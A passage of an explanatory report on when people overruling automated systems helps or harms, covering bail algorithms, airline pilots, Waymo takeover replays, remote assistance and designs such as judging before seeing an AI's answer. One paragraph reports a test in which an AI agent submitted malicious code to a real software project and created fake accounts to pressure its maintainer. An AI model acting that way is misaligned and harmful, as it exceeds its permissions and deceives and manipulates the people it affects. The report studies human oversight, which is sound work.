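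A court could not easily have picked out the better judges in advance. Experience, party and legal training didn't predict skill. Only a background in law enforcement did, and judges who had one were less likely to be in the high-skill group. Past results were a better guide, since a judge who did one percentage point worse than another, relative to the algorithm, in the first half of the period did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. A court could therefore let judges earn the right to overrule the algorithm, if it could score their overrides.

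### Letting a lottery settle some disagreements

A court could obtain the missing outcomes by having the judge record a decision and, whenever the algorithm's differed, choosing between the two at random. About half of the people whom only the judge would detain would then go free, as would about half of those whom only the algorithm would detain. If the first group committed more misconduct than the second, the judge would be the better predictor.

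To distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 15%, the court would need about 700 released defendants in each group. That would take roughly a year and a half if its judges disagreed with the algorithm as often as those studied by Angelova and colleagues. Many courts would refuse to decide anyone's liberty by lottery, though they could limit the lottery to borderline cases where either decision would be defensible. Hospitals could check disagreements more easily where a reliable test exists, by giving it to a random sample of the patients about whom the doctor and the AI disagreed.

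The person would also have to write down, before the outcome was known, what they were trying to achieve and what information they had that the machine did not. Companies rarely manage this. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of forecasters said their company recorded the reasons for its adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

A test of current AI models would need to compare professionals working alone, professionals working with the AI, and the AI deciding alone, using the professionals' normal work, pay and workload. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports that Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations, has found that careful checking becomes more expensive to motivate as AI improves, because reviewers expect to find nothing. A short experiment with a bonus for accuracy could therefore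 make people look better at overruling an AI than they would be in an ordinary week.

With such records, an employer could compare overrides based on a specific fact missing from the machine's data with overrides based on a general feeling that the output is wrong. If only the first kind improved on the machine's output, the employer could require operators to name the missing fact before an override took effect.

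## Do interventions in live operations prevent more harm than they cause?

After an airliner crashes, investigators can spend years working out what the pilots did wrong, but when pilots notice and deal with a fault in flight, usually nobody records it. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) found that aviation's culture discourages people from reporting such successes because they regard adapting to a disturbance as part of the job.

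It is hard to tell from accident statistics whether interventions prevent more harm than they cause. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that when only about one flight in ten million ends in a fatal accident, a safety improvement can take up to six years to show in the figures.

### NASA's estimate for airline pilots

In *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning* (2021), NASA researcher Jon Holbrook tried to compare human successes and failures in aviation. He started from 244 million airline jet departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016, of which 388 ended in an accident, or about one in 629,000. Earlier research had implicated human error in 70% to 80% of accidents, and Holbrook used the higher figure. For the successes, he used a finding that pilots manage aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights.

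| | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 195,199,690 | 78 |

Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000. The same answer comes from the rates:

629,000 × 0.20 / 0.80 ≈ 157,000

*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by a NASA team in the magazine of the pilots' union ALPA, estimates that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each time human error contributed to an accident. The team calls this a thought exercise. The union has an interest in the answer because it campaigns against flying airliners with fewer than two pilots.

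Removing pilots would also remove whatever they do to prevent accidents, which the 80% figure does not measure. The estimate of 157,000 is a reply to people who think that removing pilots would remove most accidents. Holbrook and colleagues cite Uber's 2016 plan for air taxis, in which the company noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators should move to full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook and Null (2023) add in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* that a design meant to protect a system from human error can take away people's ability to step in. These objections hold even if the estimate is far too high.

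### Why an intervention is not an averted accident

A 2013 report by a working group of the airline industry and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, used data from trained observers who sat in on 9,155 normal flights around the world. It reported that malfunctions were "a threat" on 20% of normal flights. That figure doesn't show how serious each malfunction was, or what would have happened if the pilots had done nothing.

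Holbrook and colleagues describe these malfunctions as requiring the crew to intervene, which is fair, because the FAA group also found that pilots regularly manage malfunctions with checklists. The union magazine's article goes further and says the crew's intervention kept the flight safe every time. If each intervention had prevented an accident, a fifth of all airline flights would have had one without the crew's action. The FAA group points out that backup systems or set procedures cover most of the ways parts can fail.

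The figure of 157,000 is more useful as a break-even point. Human error contributed to about 310 accidents in the ten years. To have prevented more accidents than they contributed to, pilots would have needed to prevent more than 310 others by managing malfunctions. That is only about 31 a year worldwide, or one in every 157,000 flights with a malfunction.

Pilots probably prevent more harm than they cause, but nobody has measured this. The FAA group reviewed 20 major incidents that fell short of accidents, and more than half involved malfunctions whose risk the pilots had managed. In 2008, for example, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow, and the crew kept the aircraft under control with its wings level until it hit the ground. The group also reviewed 26 accidents. Investigators had identified a manual flying error in over 60%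 of them, and in about a quarter the pilots had been overconfident in the automation. But the group selected all these events because they concerned the systems that manage an aircraft's flight path, and it warned against using them to estimate how often such events happen. The ratio of successful incidents to accidents therefore can't show whether pilots prevent more harm than they cause.

The estimate also leaves out much of what pilots do. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60% of normal flights, and crews completed only one flight in ten as originally entered in the flight computer. But the estimate also leaves out human errors that reduced an aircraft's safety margin without causing an accident.

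Operators can perform both well and badly in the same incident. Holbrook describes an Airbus that began to descend from 24,000 feet by itself while its pilots were discussing a possible runway change. They stopped the descent 400 feet lower, at about the moment the controller called to ask about their altitude. The aircraft wasn't responding to the control panel, and the pilots put off the controller's questions while they dealt with it. Holbrook credits them with preparing for the arrival and reordering their tasks, but also records distraction and a loss of awareness. A count of interventions would include this as a success, although the controller had noticed the problem too.

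Even an intervention that pilots practise and airlines recommend can create new risks. When an aircraft is too fast or too high on its approach, pilots can abandon the landing and go around for another attempt. The FAA group found that pilots went around on only 3% of such approaches, and that the aircraft exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for its flaps, in 98% of those go-arounds. Of all the poorly controlled approaches, 87% ended in a landing within every limit. This doesn't mean that pilots should continue to land, because overrunning a runway is much worse than briefly exceeding a flap speed.

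Much of what crews do is also never scored as helpful or harmful. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% fully followed the height and route of the published arrival procedure. Some of the other crews were presumably avoiding storms and others may have made mistakes, but the flight tracks alone can't distinguish them. The airline record therefore supports the break-even figure of one in 157,000, but it doesn't support any ratio of accidents prevented to accidents caused.

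Most of these interventions are also not overrides in the sense used here, because the pilot is not rejecting a machine's advice. A pilot who shuts down a failed engine, for example, is responding to broken equipment. The estimate is therefore much better evidence about whether airliners need pilots than about whether pilots are right when they disagree with an automatic system.

### What accident inquiries add

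An inquiry can sometimes establish what would have happened if a person had left the machine alone. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor system. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. But an instrument suggested that the system had too much water, so the operators cut the flow back, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been a fairly minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

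The operators' override made the outcome worse, at great expense. They relied on a second source of information, but it was wrong in exactly the conditions where they needed it. The water-level instrument was misleading while the valve was leaking, and a panel light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, which the operators took to mean that it had closed.

A second source also misled the crew of a Russian passenger jet over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. The jet was on a collision course with a cargo aircraft. Their collision-warning systems exchanged data and issued coordinated instructions for the passenger jet to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. A Swiss air traffic controller, who couldn't see those instructions, told the passenger jet to descend. Its crew obeyed him, while the cargo crew followed their warning system. Both aircraft descended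 and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

German investigators found that the international rules for conflicts between a collision warning and a controller's instruction were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, then made explicit that pilots must follow the warning even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

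This rule removes pilots' discretion only during collision warnings, and the reasons for it are specific to that situation. Pilots have only seconds to act, the two systems have more current data than the controller, and a crew that departs from its instruction can undo the other crew's correct response. These reasons would not justify telling pilots to obey an autopilot that is descending for no reason.

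The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong output, killed three airmen during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified each as an enemy missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust its software.

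The crew that fired at the Tornado also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace, according to the British inquiry. Like anyone who approved the Minab strike from the target record alone, they had little to check the machine's classification against. Training them to be more sceptical might have made them hesitate, but they would also have hesitated over real missiles.

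In January 2026, a remote operator gave a wrong answer to a driverless Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The car was empty, and the bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent Waymo's remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the agent replied.

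The agent turned a correct stop into an illegal manoeuvre, so this was a spoil, although the agent may not have thought of the answer as overruling anything. This one case doesn't show that the software would generally do better alone. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, Austin's school district had counted at least 19 incidents of Waymo cars breaking the law around its buses. The NTSB notes that in December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo had told regulators it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the number of incidents that involved a remote agent.

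One successful intervention came from someone whose job did not involve supervising AI. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing an AI agent with access to the live internet. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute says no harm resulted. In the terms used earlier, the maintainer was a gate, and could examine the code itself instead of relying on the agent's description of it.

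These cases show that people in live operations sometimes prevent harm, sometimes cause it and sometimes let errors through. They don't show the ratio of harm prevented to harm caused in nuclear plants, air defence or software projects. Three Mile Island and the false missile warnings are famous for how they ended, so they can't show how often overrides go wrong. To estimate even roughly how often software maintainers intervene wrongly, someone would have to count the harmless contributions they refuse.

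### Replaying the log without the person

Engineers can count averted accidents directly with counterfactual replay. They take the log of an event in which a person stepped in and simulate what the machine would have done without the intervention. Waymo applied this method to its test cars around Phoenix, Arizona, in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). In 2019, these cars drove 6.1 million miles in automated mode with a trained operator behind the wheel.

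Every time an operator took over, engineers gave the version of the driving software that had been running in the car its position, speed and acceleration at that moment, along with the recorded sensor data. The simulation produced the path the car would have followed over the next few seconds, and the engineers checked whether it crossed the recorded path of anyone else.

Other people would have reacted to the Waymo car, so the engineers didn't count every crossing of paths in the replay as a collision. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and takes over to keep up speed. The driver behind doesn't need to brake. In the replay, without the operator's takeover, the Waymo car slows down and the recorded car behind drives straight through it. The engineers therefore replaced the other driver's recorded path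 with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision, including a realistic delay before they respond. They counted a contact only if the vehicles still touched.

Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts with vehicles or people, including one in a further 65,000 miles driven without an operator. The replays added 27 contacts that would have happened if the operator hadn't taken over. The operator had also taken over before two of the 20 actual contacts, and in the replays without the takeover, those impacts were somewhat worse. Schwall and colleagues count those two by their simulated severity, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

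| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Turning or crossing vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Without the operators, the supervised cars would have had 46 contacts instead of 19, so the operators prevented about 59% of them. They also changed the more serious outcomes. Eight of the 47 events were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of those eight were simulated.

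The operators' ability to prevent collisions depended on what they could see and do. They resolved nearly all conflicts with turning and crossing vehicles but prevented very few rear-end collisions. In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, usually while the Waymo was stationary or nearly so, and a person watching the road ahead can do little to prevent that.

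Nearly all of the contacts, actual and simulated, involved a mistake or a traffic violation by another road user. In one replay, a car comes the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. The software brakes to a stop, and the other car hits it at 29 mph. That is hard to call a machine error, but an operator who steers out of the way has still prevented a crash. The 59% is therefore the share of contacts prevented, which isn't quite the same as the share of machine errors that operators catch.

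Schwall and colleagues don't separately count the contacts that operators caused by taking over, but their figures imply that there were at most 17. Supervised cars had 19 actual contacts, and operators made two of those less severe. If interventions caused all of the other 17, operators still prevented 27, or about 1.6 for each one caused. The real ratio is probably much higher, because 13 of the 17 were rear-end collisions in which someone drove into a Waymo car that was stopped, slowing gradually or moving at a steady speed. The limit of 17 assumes that the study included every contact that followed a takeover, as it did in at least two cases.

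That ratio is the best supported in any of these industries, and it favours the operator. Replay also shows what share of interventions changed the outcome, which NASA's estimate does not. In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation showed no contact even without the takeover. Since 27 takeovers did prevent contact, there must have been at least 27,000 in total, or about one every 226 miles. Most had nothing to do with safety. Counting each takeover as an averted crash would overstate the operators' contribution at least a thousandfold.

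Waymo produced these results about its own cars with its own model of how people react, which gives one response to each situation although real drivers vary. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some drivers the model assumed were alert might have been looking away. Waymo also chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, banned them from using phones and monitored them for drowsiness, so an ordinary car owner who half-watches an automated driving system would probably prevent fewer collisions.

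Replaying events in simulation works well for cars because the outcome usually becomes clear within seconds, and the laws of motion limit what can happen in that time. A replay of Three Mile Island would have to simulate hours of a reactor's behaviour, and a replay of a bail decision would have to simulate months of someone's life.

### Newer figures for test drivers

California requires companies that test automated cars to report how often drivers take over. According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, Waymo's 2025 report covers 3.3 million test miles and 174 takeovers, or about one every 19,000 miles. Amazon's Zoox reported about one every 61,000 miles, and Nuro one every 646.

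These rates can't be compared with the one from Phoenix, because some of California's rules cover only safety-related takeovers, while Schwall and colleagues counted every exit from automated mode. The rates also don't show how many crashes the drivers prevented. Zoox's low rate could mean that its software is better, its roads are easier or its drivers wait longer before they step in. To tell these explanations apart, the companies would have to replay the takeovers and publish the results, as Waymo did for 2019.

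### Remote assistance for driverless cars

When a driverless car's software can't work out how to proceed, it sends a question or a proposed route to an agent in an office, who sees the car's camera images and replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that its agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. The software starts the exchange and can reject the advice.

This supervision is unusual because the person takes part only when the machine requests help. If a car misjudges a situation with high confidence, it doesn't send a request, so the agent can't correct it. But the agent sees far fewer routine cases than someone who approves every action, and each request at least signals that something may be unusual.

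In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote workers intervened. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to say. Markey had also asked what share of the sessions changed the vehicle's plan, which would have been a first step towards counting how many interventions prevented harm and how many caused it. The driverless-truck company Aurora answered only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Asked for any crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed, Aurora listed none and repeated that its staff don't operate the trucks. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that companies measure such sessions differently, so the numbers could mislead.

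Waymo's published figures put an upper limit on how much time its agents spend on each ride. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty at any moment for 3,000 cars, which gave over 400,000 rides a week. That amounts to about 11,760 hours of agent time a week, or less than two minutes per ride, so the agents can't be steering the cars through most of their journeys. But they would have time to give many answers as short as the one-word answer to the school-bus question.

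The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the school-bus incident casts doubt on this, and it does reveal a weakness in the design. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has already detected, such as an instruction to drive into a wall. But when it requests help because it can't tell whether a bus's signals are on, it has much less to check the answer against, so the safeguard is weakest on the questions where the car most needs a person.

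Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The agent was in Michigan, so an ordinary delay is unlikely to explain the mistake. A person can also give a wrong answer when the picture is current. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Tesla's remote workers have more direct control, since they can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin after they took over. In July 2025, a remote operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, a remote operator drove a car into a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. The monitor in the July crash had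 asked for help, so the car was apparently already in difficulty, but it hit the fence only after the operator took over.

These records alone make remote assistance look purely harmful, because companies have to report crashes to regulators but nobody has to report that an agent correctly identified a closed road and sent a car round it. That impression is as unreliable as the one from NASA's sum, for the opposite reason. The public record doesn't show whether remote assistance prevents more harm than it causes.

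A car that waits for help can also do harm. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at intersections during a blackout in San Francisco and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer had to leave the response to a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo car. A full count would include these harms to people outside the company, as well as the dangerous moves that cars avoided by stopping.

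Publishing only the number of requests for help could make robotaxis less safe. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that if a company is pressured to reduce that number, its cars may fail to ask for help when they should. The lower number would then make the cars look more independent even though they had become more dangerous.

The more useful figure is how often an agent's answer changed what the car did, and how often that change was right. Aurora says it records every session, so at least one company has the data to start with. Engineers could replay each exchange to see what the car would have done with no answer, or with the opposite one. They could also mix in questions with known answers, for example by showing agents recorded video of a school bus with its stop arms out and counting how many reply "No".

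## Can people be kept independent of the machine's answer?

Designers have tried to stop the machine's answer from changing how operators look at their own evidence by delaying the answer, hiding part of it, or keeping it from some of the people involved. They have also tried to keep operators alert or give them information the machine lacks.

### Judging before seeing the answer

The simplest remedy is to make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. They then have to examine the evidence, because they have nothing to copy. They also can't start from the machine's answer and adjust it too little, an error psychologists call anchoring.

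*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test, in which 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

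When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people given one of the three delaying designs and 49% for people with no AI. The delays therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, at 56% without a delay and 57% with one. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that the delays lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain when it was wrong. The experiment found no significant difference between the three designs, so it gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second wait. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions.

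### The heart-sound trial

A trial published in November 2026 tested having people judge before seeing the machine's answer, using a machine that became less accurate during the trial. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians and 18 final-year students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI aid was 96% accurate in validation, but had set its answers to be right for nine out of ten recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last.

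Half of the physicians saw the aid's answer before they heard each recording. The other half answered, rated their confidence, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who saw the aid's answer first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who judged first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be due to chance (the published figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points). Averaged over all four blocks, the groups did about equally well, so the judge-first group probably did slightly better earlier on. The trial gives no sign that judging first helped overall, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

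The judge-first group's initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. These physicians often had the right answer and gave it up when the aid disagreed. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the aid, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the machine. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the aid had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

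The last block is also hard to interpret because the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording to give the physicians an extra sign of a fault. The mismatch, as well as the aid's errors, may have affected the results. The physicians had no patient to examine and no other test results.

A hospital that kept the physicians' initial answers would have had a much clearer sign of the fault than the physicians did. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time on their own, and their errors are unrelated to the aid's. They would disagree with a 90% accurate aid on 30% of recordings, and with an aid that was always wrong on 75%. A hospital that tracked disagreements across many physicians could spot the increase even if every physician then deferred to the aid. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to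 detect such faults.

### Why trials of judging first disagree

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reached the opposite conclusion. Physicians in its experiment who received the AI's advice after making a diagnosis did better than those who saw it alongside the clinical information, and those with no AI did worst. The physicians thought aloud as they worked. Those who made a diagnosis first examined the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasons, and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

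The heart-sound aid answered only "normal" or "abnormal", without reasons, so its users had little to engage with. Confidence may also matter. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. That protects people whose confidence matches their accuracy, but the heart-sound physicians lost confidence while their initial answers stayed as good as before. These explanations fit the results, but neither trial tested them by varying the reasons or the confidence.

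Sometimes the person's answer influences the machine's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of the AI model GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they judged first, and 75% with no AI. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, though the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

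Clinicians who judged first had to paste their own answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of these conversations, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, but the clinician's answers sometimes influenced its own. Software could avoid this by running the AI on the case alone and holding back its answer until the clinician had finished.

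Judging first also takes time. Everett and colleagues recorded an average of 688 seconds per case when the clinician went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six participants who hadn't followed the procedure, the average when the clinician went first was 723 seconds, about 15% longer than when the AI did.

Users may resent having to make a judgement before they see the machine's answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, people who judged first rated the AI's advice as useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw it at once, though the study was too small to rule out chance. They also felt that the AI slowed them down more. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 rehabilitation doctors, argues that senior specialists can feel their authority is being challenged when advice arrives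 after they have made a judgement.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

If people abandon good answers when they see the machine's, another approach is never to show it to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a procedure for yes-or-no decisions called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
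3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that answer is final.

In the parts factory, the inspector with a separate gauge disagreed with the machine on 180 parts in 1,000 and couldn't tell which of them was wrong. A second inspector with a third gauge, also right nine times in ten, would settle 162 of those disagreements correctly. The other 18, plus the 10 parts that both the machine and the first inspector got wrong, would leave 28 parts misjudged instead of 100.

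If people are right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and all their errors are unrelated, then

accuracy of the tree = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

The terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two, the second person must also be right. For someone who sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision alone, the formula becomes

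accuracy with advice = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*qH*

*H* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right and they are wrong, and *F* is how often they switch when the AI is wrong and they are right. Using advice well requires a high *H* and a low *F*, so people have to tell good advice from bad. The tree only requires them to judge the case itself well.

Berger and colleagues applied both approaches to ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrest. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. They were also reluctant to switch, although the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

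The second person in the tree, who had not been shown the AI's answer, agreed with it 71% of the time when the AI was right, but disagreed only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Cases that misled the AI often misled people too.

The tree was more accurate than advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The published averages also allow a rough comparison with the AI working alone.

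| Per 100 cases | Saves | Spoils | Errors compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with the AI's advice | 10 | 14 | About 4 more |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 6 | 6 | About the same |

On average, the tree removed the harm people did by overruling the AI, but it didn't improve on the AI. Results varied by task. When people could hardly do the task themselves, as with spotting fake hotel reviews, those who saw the AI's verdict and knew its accuracy did better than the tree.

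The tree also gives less protection when the machine fails. It was about 10 points more accurate than a person with advice when the AI was right, but 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because both people then had to be right. An employer mainly worried about a rare but serious machine failure might reasonably prefer the person with advice, despite the extra errors when the AI is right.

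Berger and colleagues calculated these results by pairing answers that people had already given without AI. In a real workplace, a second person who is called in only after a disagreement will know that the case is contested, and may judge it differently. An employer could hide which cases are contested by also sending the second person some where the first person and the AI agreed, but this would add work.

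Even without that, the tree needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior staff for this role. When the first person was among the weakest third, the tree was 17 points more accurate than advice if the second person came from the strongest third, but about a point less accurate than advice if the second person also came from the weakest third.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

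A machine can also show people what it found and withhold its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested this with people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The study's AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while people working without it were right 75.1% of the time.

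The researchers first divided the work by the AI's confidence. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and accepted its most common verdict if more than 62% of the valid runs agreed. People judged the other 280 sentences, on which the AI was right only 60.5% of the time.

Different groups then saw different parts of the AI's work on these harder sentences. People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

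Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may still be useful when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. A reader who sees only the quotations can draw a better one. But the AI still chose what to quote, so this display protects readers from errors in its reasoning more than from gaps in its search. If the AI never found the page that disproves a sentence, the reader would have to look for it, as these participants were free to do.

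When several people judged each hard sentence from the quotations, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time and got about 69 more sentences right than the AI alone. At the pace these people worked, the judging took roughly 120 hours, or about an hour and three-quarters for each extra correct answer. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

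The benefit of the quotations faded with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set without help. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate overall. A display tested on new staff could therefore have a different effect on them a few months later.

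### Planting errors to keep people alert

Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell screeners whether they spotted the weapons. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes a similar test for people who oversee AI. Employers would plant known errors, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must hand over the decision. Neely cites the heart-sound trial as a reason for such tests but doesn't cite any trial of the tests themselves.

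Planting errors clearly helps measure how well people catch mistakes, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms and Anthropic did with dangerous commands. There is less evidence that planting errors improves people's work. The closest evidence comes from laboratory search tasks, in which bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also raised false alarms.

Those false alarms could outweigh the benefit. If a machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and all mistakes are equally bad, the operator with a d′ of 1.6 should catch almost none of the errors. If the employer plants another 40 errors, about 5% of what the operator sees will be wrong. An operator who adjusts to that rate would catch one or two of the 10 real errors but reject about four correct outputs. Planting errors is worthwhile only if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting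 a correct output. This calculation covers only the change in threshold, so planting errors would help more if it also kept people's minds from wandering.

The planted errors in this example would add 4% to the operator's workload. Someone would also have to make them realistic, keep them secret and ensure that none took effect. After 2,500 real outputs, the operator would have reviewed 100 planted errors, enough for the employer to roughly estimate the catch rate.

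### Giving people a source the machine lacks

A separate sensor or record can give the operator information that the machine never had, which none of these methods does. For example, direct sensor data showed that the missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false. But people may use a separate source less once they have seen the machine's answer.

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examines radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Without the AI, the history brought radiologists closer to a fully informed assessment, especially in the cases where it could help most. When radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, the pattern reversed, and their assessments moved further from that benchmark in those cases.

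Some loss in the history's value is reasonable, because a radiologist with a more precise reading of the image needs the history less. But the loss was about 2.6 times what that would justify. The radiologists kept working just as actively, but they engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction. Only the most skilled group did not show this effect.

A hospital could ask radiologists to write down what the history suggests before showing them the AI's prediction. But the heart-sound physicians recorded a judgement first and then abandoned it. It may be safer to send the case to a second radiologist whenever the note and the prediction conflict, which would combine the confirmation tree with a separate source. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

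How much work a separate source of information takes depends mostly on whether it already exists. A clinician only has to read a patient's clinical history. A factory that buys a second gauge must also maintain it and calibrate it against something other than the first gauge, or the two will make the same errors.
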